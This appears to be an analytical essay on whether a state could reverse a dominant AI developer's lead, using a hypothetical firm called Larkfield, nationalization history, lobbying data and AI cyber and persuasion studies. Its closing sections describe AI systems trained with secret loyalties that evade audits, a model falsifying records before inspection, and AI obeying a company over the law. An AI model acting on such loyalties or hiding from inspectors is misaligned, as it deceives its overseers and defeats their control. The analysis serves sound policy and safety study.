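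A small government stake could make dominance harder to reverse. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a developer might find it cheaper to give up equity than to face an antitrust case. He would put any public stake in a fund that has no voting control and is separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. That would help, but Larkfield's regulators and the fund's managers might still answer to the same president.

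### The morning after a takeover

Suppose Congress passes a law allowing the government to take over Larkfield. Officials would first need the model weights. Larkfield keeps copies in its own data centres and in others it rents from cloud companies, and a handful of engineers can access them. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Officials could secure every copy they knew of and still not know whether someone had taken another before they arrived.

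Larkfield may rent most of its computers from a cloud company. If so, the government would take over a rental contract, and the cloud company's engineers would keep the machines running, so a takeover law would have to bind that company as well. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators of frontier AI, citing Amazon's reported role in alerting officials to the Fable 5 jailbreak. If frontier AI increasingly depends on a handful of these providers, they may share control over releases with developers and governments.

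Officials can't compel the staff to stay. American employees can generally resign when they like, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, well below what Epoch AI estimates a junior research scientist earns at either company. A state-owned Larkfield could pay more, but Anthropic's listing has made thousands of its current and former employees rich on paper, and people in that position don't need to stay for the money.

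Truman's officials had an easier task when they seized the steel mills in 1952. Sawyer asked the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as managers for the government, and the workers kept making the same steel. A small technical staff could also keep Larkfield's existing model running for a while. The Pentagon used Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, which shows that a state can operate a finished model without its developer's daily help.

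Building the next one is harder. In the breakup example, Larkfield was 36 units of progress ahead and made 10 units a month, while its rival made 6. Suppose half the researchers leave after a takeover, Larkfield's pace falls to 4, and the rival hires enough of them to reach 7. The rival then gains 3 units a month and catches up in a year. The takeover would have ended Larkfield's dominance by damaging the company, even if the government had hoped to keep the lead for itself.

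That result depends on people still doing most of the research. If Larkfield's models could do most of it, officials could lose most of the staff and still keep research going at much the same pace, provided the models worked as faithfully for them as for the previous owners. A takeover therefore becomes more valuable to a state that wants Larkfield's lead as Larkfield automates more of its research.

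### Soft nationalization and Chinese steering

Because a full takeover is awkward, governments tend to prefer control without ownership. According to the Cairo Review, Washington is likely to proceed in stages. Officials would first ask for information about models and large computing clusters, then require approval for some training runs and releases, and later direct part of a developer's capacity to classified work. They would consider outright ownership only if these measures failed or a crisis broke out.

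The United States is near the start of that path. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licences for frontier models and set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government 30 days of access before release. Several executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this access whether or not the law requires it. Anthropic's commitments after the Fable 5 affair also suggest a move toward state control. This is soft nationalization in the sense that state control grows while the shareholders remain the owners.

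The Chinese government starts from a stronger position. It requires developers to register their models, reviews their security and data practices, allocates compute, and can issue informal instructions through party channels, so it has less need to seize a company. A Cairo Review essay argues that seizure could also backfire. Chinese developers depend on ambitious engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a state-run laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to chips. The essay relies heavily on official policy language, which is better evidence of what Beijing intends than of what happens when a developer refuses to comply.

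The Chinese government can redirect a developer quickly, but its supervision may stifle the company. The US government leaves developers more freedom, so it may have to improvise in an emergency, as it did in June. Neither approach is designed to end a developer's lead, because both governments want strong national developers.

US government control may also help foreign rivals. If officials can withdraw a US model overnight, customers abroad have a reason to choose an open-weight Chinese model that nobody can switch off. A government that took more control of Larkfield could unintentionally weaken the company's market position.

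### Would a takeover only transfer dominance?

If the takeover goes well, Larkfield's lead survives, and the executive controls it along with the police, the army and the tax office. Bank and hospital managers who disliked Larkfield could at least look for another supplier, but they can't switch governments. The executive can also arrest critics, which Larkfield could never do.

A government could also do more than a private owner to hold back rivals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. She notes that the president might use emergency powers over supplies to claim the scarce compute. This would amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere, although lawyers dispute whether the powers reach that far. Such a ban would end market reversibility.

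The government could avoid this by licensing Larkfield's model to every competitor, or by publishing the weights if it judged the risk of misuse acceptable. A takeover followed by either step would reduce dominance, but the officials making that decision would be giving up their own advantage.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalization and small government ownership stakes. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and expects officials who co-own AI systems to end up choosing which firms to support and which applications to allow. He fears this would harm both free speech and innovation, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

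Supporters of public ownership reply that a few unelected executives already make these choices. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict mass job losses from their products can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the left to go further and expropriate the companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. But seizure by that same state would not by itself weaken the companies' ties to it.

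Thierer's argument is convincing as long as several developers are close to the lead, as they are now. If Larkfield's last serious rival had given up, there would be little competition left to protect, and Thierer's taxes would leave the same executives in charge. The case for public ownership assumes that the public controls whoever votes its shares. Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate all seven commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Their independence would also depend on whether the president could dismiss them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent federal boards while they challenged their dismissal.

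### Can anyone reverse the state's own power?

Courts reversed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 55 days because he lacked authority from Congress. They would have much weaker grounds for reversing a takeover that Congress had authorized. Congress may also deliberately limit the courts' role when it writes a law to allow fast takeovers. In 2008 it let a federal agency take temporary control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and barred courts from restraining the agency's use of its powers. The agency still controlled both companies seventeen years later.

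Elections can remove the people who run Larkfield, but their successors inherit the company. Elections are also slow. If officials took over early in 2027, the next president would not take office until January 2029, so the current one would have two years of access to the best available surveillance and propaganda tools.

Congress could repeal the takeover law, but a president who wanted to keep Larkfield could veto the repeal. Ending the takeover would then require two-thirds of both houses, although a simple majority and a willing president had been enough to begin it. Congress also cannot reserve the right to cancel the takeover without the president's signature, because the Supreme Court ruled out such arrangements in 1983.

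Congress can, however, write an end date into the law. If the power expires after eighteen months, the president needs both houses to renew it, and a majority in either one can end the takeover by refusing. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models, backed by internal audits and protection for staff who dissent. Such a board would be useful between votes, but only if the president cannot simply replace its members, a condition that also applies to Sanders's commission.

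The United States has ended a takeover this way before. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime statute. Congress then set the owners' compensation and limited how long federal control could last after the war, and the companies had their lines back by March 1920. Model weights, unlike railway tracks, can be copied, so a law for Larkfield would also need a clause on what happens to the government's copies when it returns the company.

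## Are legal powers enough to keep dominance reversible?

Congress could pass a carefully drafted takeover law with an end date and never use it. Governments often leave valid powers unused, or use them and fail, for reasons unrelated to how capable a company's AI is.

### The case for relying on the law

A company exists because a state registers it. Larkfield owns its chips, protects its trade secrets and collects its bills because courts enforce property rights and contracts. The same courts can freeze its bank accounts, hand its assets to an administrator and jail directors who defy an order, and Larkfield has no such power over judges. Even Zingales (2017), who worries more than most economists about corporate power, notes in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* that the largest companies lack the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people.

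A leading AI developer is also easy to find, because it cannot hide or quickly move a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that a state could cut a developer off from a public electricity grid, or threaten to, and restrict its supply of chips.

If the existing law is too weak, the legislature can write a new one. Zingales cites an 1889 cartoon that mocked the US Senate as a chamber of, by and for monopolists. Yet by 1907 Congress had banned companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, in 1914 it made antitrust enforcement easier, and in 1933 it separated investment banks from commercial banks. Executives know that Congress can do this again, and the threat alone makes them more cooperative. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours without police involvement.

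This argument is convincing about an open confrontation, because the US government would win if it used every power it has against a company in California. But legal authority only permits officials to give an order. To have real ability, they must also be able to get the intended result and be willing to accept the consequences.

Legal powers are not enough if a regulator doesn't make using them a priority. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote a rule that made it easier for large shareholders to nominate company directors. The Business Roundtable, which lobbies for chief executives, sued, and a court struck the rule down because the SEC had not properly analysed its costs and benefits. The SEC could have done the analysis and tried again. The economist Luigi Zingales offered to do it for free, but the SEC's chairwoman told him the agency had many other items on its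 agenda.

### What officials don't know

Officials can't halt a training run or secure a set of weights without knowing that it exists. Singh and Reuel give the example of GPT-4, whose size, hardware, training compute and training data OpenAI declined to disclose. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep such details from competitors, but withholding them from the public leaves regulators uninformed too.

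Secrecy can delay legal liability for decades. According to Zingales, the chemical company DuPont polluted the local water around one of its plants in West Virginia, but it put off being held liable for over three decades by hiding information and relying on trade-secret law. Since 1977, federal law had required companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals. Larkfield's window for action is 36 months, so a delay a tenth as long would use up all of it.

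A state can, however, force a company to reveal a lot. Investigators can demand documents under threat of prosecution, employees can report what they have seen, and regulators can insist on early access to models. Anthropic has promised the US government such access since June. A lawyer for a local farmer eventually obtained DuPont's files through a lawsuit.

These tools work best when somebody already has a specific suspicion, as the farmer with dying cattle did. If Larkfield used an unreleased model to speed up its research, outsiders would see no damage that prompted them to ask. Officials would therefore need continuous access to the company, because a right to demand documents helps only if they know which ones to request.

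Officials could also act in ignorance and order Larkfield to shut everything down, but the hospitals and the tax office would then lose their service too.

### Why SpaceX kept its contracts

In June 2025 President Trump and Elon Musk fell out in public, and Trump suggested cutting the government's ties with Musk's businesses. One of them, SpaceX, launches military satellites and carries NASA's astronauts. The Japan Times reported, citing four people familiar with the order, that the White House told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, in preparation for possible retaliation.

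*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that on 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies to complete "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether viable competitors existed.

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had searched SpaceX's contracts for potential waste and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them (Political Wire, *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital*, 2025; Semafor, *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat*, 2025). The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so this is not an official finding, but later events are consistent with it. In June 2025 Pentagon officials had considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in Golden Dome, a planned missile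 defence system, but by April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was expected to help develop the system's operating software. Trump and Musk had reconciled by then, which may partly explain the change.

Officials reportedly worried about losing SpaceX's services, and that was probably a bigger obstacle to cancelling its contracts than the law. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience and compensate the supplier. SpaceX could have argued, though, that the government was punishing its owner for his opinions. Anthropic later won one of its two cases with that argument.

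How much they would have lost depended on the service. The Pentagon could, at least in principle, buy launches elsewhere. In April 2025 it divided 54 future missions among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). But SpaceX's Falcon 9 flies far more often than the other two companies' rockets, according to Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*. NASA had no domestic alternative for astronauts. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in a letter that SpaceX's Dragon capsule was the only American craft able to carry them to and from the International Space Station. Musk threatened to take Dragon out of service during the quarrel (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025, *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions*). He withdrew the threat within hours.

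NASA had tried to avoid this position. In 2014 it hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts, under contracts worth up to $2.6 billion for SpaceX and $4.2 billion for Boeing. Boeing's capsule took its first crew to the station in June 2024, but NASA distrusted its thrusters and brought it back empty. The two astronauts came home the following March on SpaceX's Dragon, and NASA still had no second supplier it could rely on, more than ten years after it started paying for one.

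### What a replacement is worth

The Pentagon needed around eight months to replace Claude, but it could choose among Google, OpenAI and xAI. A rough formula shows how much such competitors matter:

cost of dropping a supplier = monthly loss without it × months until a replacement works.

Suppose ending Larkfield's dominance is worth €10 billion to its host state, but doing without the company would cost the state €500 million a month in uncollected taxes and disrupted services until a replacement is ready. If a comparable rival can take over in eight months, the switch costs €4 billion and the state should go ahead. If somebody first has to build a comparable model, which takes 36 months, the switch costs €18 billion and the state will put up with Larkfield. The state has the same legal powers in both cases, so political reversibility depends partly on market reversibility.

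Continuing to use Larkfield during the switch, as the Pentagon did with Claude, can reduce the cost, but the formula leaves this out. It works only if the supplier cooperates or cannot reach the deployed model. A less cooperative supplier might threaten to withdraw its product, as Musk did with Dragon.

The company depends on the state too. SpaceX needs launch licences and government money, and Larkfield needs permits and electricity. A government that cannot do without the service could also take over the company, although it might then lose the researchers who build new versions.

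Foreign governments can't seize a dominant company based in another country. Ukraine relies on SpaceX's satellite internet in battle, but the European Union can't seize the company or its satellites. In March 2025, according to Semafor, the EU recommended developing its own providers.

### How market power becomes political power

Even a government that has a replacement ready may not want to act, because the company can use its money to influence the people who decide. Zingales argues that economic and political power reinforce each other.

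A company with market power earns profits that a change in the law could take away, so it has more reason than a small competitor to influence the law. It is also better able to do so, because officials expect it to be around in ten years and can believe an unspoken promise of a future job. If the company uses its influence to block competitors or weaken enforcement, it earns more and has still more to protect. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

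Suppose a rule protects €10 billion of Larkfield's annual profit, and lobbying would raise the chance of keeping the rule by ten percentage points. Larkfield should then be willing to spend up to €1 billion a year on lobbying. If the rule costs 100 million customers €100 each a year, hardly any of them will hire a lobbyist to fight it.

Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion in revenue. Zingales suggests that companies need to spend little because the public is badly organised, and that officials may fear losing the chance of a later career in business even if nobody threatens them. He therefore judges corporate power by its results. He cites Thomas Lambert's finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. He also cites the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which dropped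 an antitrust case against Google although its staff had concluded that the company unlawfully maintained its monopoly.

This argument is hard to disprove, because a company's heavy spending and its light spending can both count as signs of power. Google's later history also counts against a closed circle. The FTC's retreat in early 2013 delayed action against the company by nearly eight years, but the Justice Department sued in 2020 and won. Zingales himself thinks reformers broke the circle in the United States between 1907 and the 1940s. A reply from the American Institute for Economic Research objects that he misses the possibility that governments could take de facto control of companies. But he does warn that an overly strong state will expropriate companies, and he wants neither the state nor companies to dominate.

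### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the two networks' spending and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter safeguards |
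| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower figure, from a tracker that found AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

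Leading the Future's candidates won 41 races, but many were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such a record can mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a win rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The most expensive election fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite having more AI money on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) notes that Lasher was already the favourite and was backed by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, so neither network can claim to have decided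 the race.

In the general election, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

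Musk, whose company xAI is a leading developer, spent far more than both networks combined. NDTV Profit puts his total at over $445 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

These defeats are good evidence that developers cannot buy an election when voters are angry. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Public First's victories are harder to interpret. It helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, but part of its money came from Anthropic, which those laws would bind. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and still benefit if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

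Campaign spending may have more influence after an election than during it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White predicted that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates. The threat is weaker now, but a company that only wants to prevent a law needs few allies. Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. The difficulty of passing laws can also work against the industry when it wants one. The Markup (2025) reported that the Senate removed a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025, even though the ban's supporters had already shortened it to five years.

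Developers also have far more money than the agencies that police them. For the 2024 financial year, Congress gave the FTC about $426 million, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division $233 million and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, $191 million. The total was about $850 million. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it matched the agencies' combined annual budgets in less than ten days.

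The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Anthropic spends much of its revenue on compute, and an agency does not have to outspend a company to beat it in court. The Antitrust Division won its search case against Google, whose annual revenue is more than a thousand times the division's budget. But a small budget limits how many cases an agency can run at once and how many engineers it can hire, so it is a bigger problem for inspecting developers than for suing them.

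### When leaders fear a rival country

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the company that made its equipment. The Defense Department wanted to keep the two together because of their military work, and its opposition helped AT&T settle the case in 1956 without a breakup. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its next case against AT&T, again citing national security. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, refused, and AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982.

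AI developers can make a similar appeal. Singh and Reuel note that competition between the United States and China gives governments a reason to offer developers regulatory loopholes and shield them from antitrust cases. A president weighing a measure against Larkfield has to compare the harm from its dominance with the risk of falling behind China. If she thinks falling behind would be ten times as bad as leaving Larkfield alone, she will reject any measure that raises the chance of falling behind by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance, and Larkfield has an incentive to give a high estimate.

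Many measures would add very little to the risk of the US falling behind China. A ban on exclusive chip contracts does not slow US research, and may speed it up by giving other US developers more chips. Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales in June, a short time compared with the seven months by which Chinese models had trailed US ones on average. Voters may not share the fear of falling behind either. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" had failed in places where the party needed it to work.

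The reply is weaker for an order that would stop Larkfield from using its best model for research, because that would reduce its lead over foreign developers as well as domestic ones. Political leaders will therefore be most reluctant to take the measures that would do most to end its dominance.

### How Britain took back power from the East India Company

The English East India Company resisted the state that created it for far longer than any modern antitrust defendant has. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a 15-year monopoly on trade with Asia. When Parliament later authorised a competitor, Zingales recounts, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly renewed.

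By 1764 the East India Company effectively ruled Bengal, and it soon collected taxes there. By 1803 it had around 200,000 soldiers. Parliament reduced its power in stages.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal, and required reports to ministers | Its trade, territory and most appointments |
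| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control to supervise its government of India | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except for tea | The China trade and the government of India |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining monopolies and its commercial business | The government of India and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1858 | Transferred its rule and armies to the Crown | The dividend, until 1874 |

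Parliament succeeded partly because the company kept needing something from it. The 1773 Act came with a rescue loan when the company was close to bankruptcy. After that, the company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years, which gave its opponents a date to prepare for. Potential competitors, including merchants and manufacturers who wanted to trade with India, campaigned for the 1813 Act. The directors sat in London, within reach of British courts, and never used their army against Britain. In 1858 the Crown kept most of the company's officials and soldiers, so it didn't have to build a new administration.

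Ending the company's rule took 85 years from the first Act because the company benefited from the same obstacles that could protect Larkfield. A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so a war might be over before ministers learned of it. Ministers also relied on the company's money, found its army useful against France, and had nobody else ready to govern Bengal. Members of Parliament owned its shares, and its returning officials bought seats in Parliament. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a much stronger law, which would have let commissioners named by Parliament run the company. The company campaigned against it, King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and Fox's government fell. Parliament passed the milder 1784 Act instead. It ended the company's rule only after a large part of the company's army rebelled in 1857.

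Britain took 85 years to reverse the East India Company's dominance, and it had that long because the company's power in India never became power over the British government. A government dealing with Larkfield cannot count on having enough time, even if its laws are better than those of 1773.

The people of Bengal had far less time. After the drought of 1769, the East India Company raised its land tax, and about one in three Bengalis starved. Zingales puts the deaths at more than ten million, though historians dispute the number. The 1858 Act did not return power to Indian rulers either. Britain exiled the last Mughal emperor that year and governed India until 1947. The company's shareholders, by contrast, received £630,000 a year from Indian taxes starting in 1834, and when the payments ended in 1874, they got back twice the face value of their stock.

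## Could a developer's own AI weaken the state's ability to act?

Companies have long protected themselves from the state with money, secrecy and indispensable services. A leading AI developer might one day also have systems that do the work of lobbyists, intelligence analysts, hackers and soldiers. In a 2026 essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that states could come to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

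### Cotra's argument

Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and Cotra expects that people will similarly need AI to defend against others who use it. AI systems can now find so many vulnerabilities in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Auditors may soon need AI to spot AI-generated fraud, readers may need it to filter propaganda, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down anyone.

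This reliance is tolerable while a state can choose its supplier, and Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Other AI systems might then be no match for the leader's, and the police and armed forces would have to depend on one company. If that company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive over the chain of command, the government's AI systems would in effect be double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

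| Premise | Does it depend on a rapid acceleration of AI research? |
|---|---|
| Defending against AI takes AI | No, and it is already partly true in software security |
| One company's AI gets far ahead of everyone else's | Yes |
| Human institutions and rival AI systems cannot defend against it | Yes |
| The police and armed forces run on this AI | No, but with several equal suppliers they could switch |
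| The AI obeys the company ahead of the law | No, this depends on how the company trains it |
| Alternatively, the company keeps the AI and builds weapons that threaten the army | Yes |

Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers would quickly leave its competitors far behind, but she gives no figure. Anthropic has so far found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research, so the premises that depend on rapid acceleration are still forecasts. Without them, her argument is about dependence on AI suppliers in general, a much smaller problem than dependence on one company that nobody can resist.

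Larkfield could escape an order without overpowering the state. Political reversal requires legal authority, information, means of enforcement, the will to act and enough time, and Larkfield's AI would only have to remove one of them.

### Persuading voters and officials

Persuasion by a developer's AI could weaken the state's will to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

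The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics by vote and did about eight hours of paid research, and the most persuasive could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Further shift by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
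| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 before. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

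In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

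None of the experiments measured how anyone voted, and a two-point change on an attitude scale can't be read as the same change in an election. Participants were paid to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first. The AI also had no stake in the policies it argued for, and voters might distrust Larkfield's chatbot if it argued against regulating Larkfield. No minister or regulator took part, and no developer was using the AI to defend itself.

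Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, which gives a developer an advantage that the experiments could not test. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if all campaigns have equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers can decide which positions it will argue for. In the 2026 midterms, developers' money failed to win many close races. No one knows whether months of repeated conversations would work better.

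### Legal work, advice and secrecy

Cheap legal work would mainly slow the state down. US agencies have to respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency overlooks a good objection. Suppose a regulator has 50 lawyers who each need two days to answer an objection, so together they answer 25 a day. If Larkfield's AI produces 100 serious objections a day, the backlog grows by 75 a day.

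Companies flooded a public consultation in 2017 without advanced AI. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake and that the broadband industry had funded a campaign behind 8.5 million of them. These comments probably changed little, because the commission's majority already wanted the repeal and an agency can discard copies more easily than 100 different and competent legal arguments.

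The regulator can also use AI to sort the objections and draft replies, and judges can limit the length of filings and punish frivolous ones. Larkfield would gain a lasting advantage only if its AI were much better than the regulator's. AI could plausibly delay a major case against a developer, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

As AI gives better strategic advice, it could weaken both the state's will to act and the quality of its information. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example in which a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models that run on systems built by one of those companies forecast collapse and defeat by China, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Each forecast could be defensible on its own, which would make bias toward the company hard to prove.

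Analysts at the Pentagon have already used Claude to draft reports for commanders, but there is no good evidence that any model can reliably outmanoeuvre a government. Strategy is harder for a model to learn than coding, since a bad decision may take years to fail and the reason is often unclear. For now, a minister who distrusts Larkfield's forecast can get a second one from a competitor's model.

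An unreleased model more directly reduces what the state knows. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that such models could give a company capabilities usually associated with states, including sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. A model might also help hide itself, for example by falsifying records before an inspection, but this is still conjecture. Larkfield can keep a model hidden without such help as long as nobody has a right to inspect its internal research.

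Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Customers and rivals would then have access to the same capabilities, and officials would know what existed. But if a model were good at hacking, the rule would also put it on sale to everyone. Anthropic avoided this by restricting Mythos 5.

### Cyber capability

A developer whose AI could break into government networks might use it to read a regulator's plans or disrupt the systems officials need to enforce an order.

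The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured rapid progress in AI cyber capabilities. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models with human experts on the length of cyber tasks they can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend.

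On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

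The network had no human defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

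AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results are therefore a better guide to what a developer could do than to what an ordinary customer could do, since a developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it does not link them to any developer acting for its own benefit. If Larkfield hacked its own government, it would be committing a serious crime and the authorities would know where to find it, so its leaders would have little temptation to try unless they expected to win the whole conflict.

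### Secret loyalties and new weapons

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or organisation against those it appears to serve. If Larkfield's host state planned arrests or steered drones with a model secretly loyal to Larkfield, those operations could fail just when the state acted against Larkfield. Running the model on government computers would not prevent this, because the loyalty would be in the model's weights. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even after delivery.

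Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty to a politician in small models. Auditors who could only test the models from outside mostly missed it, though checking the training data revealed it. This is good evidence that outside tests can fail, but nobody has shown that a developer has sold a government a secretly loyal model, or that such a loyalty would survive years of use in a complex organisation. To plan ahead and adapt its plot to events, a secretly loyal model would have to be far more capable than the ones in the experiment.

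New military technology would threaten the state's last means of enforcement, which is force. Cotra finds it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could rapidly develop weapons able to threaten the US military. There is no direct evidence for this yet. To turn designs into weapons, Larkfield would also need materials, factories and somewhere to test them, all of which officials might notice. A fast enough acceleration could shorten the design work to weeks, but it would not automatically speed up factory construction.

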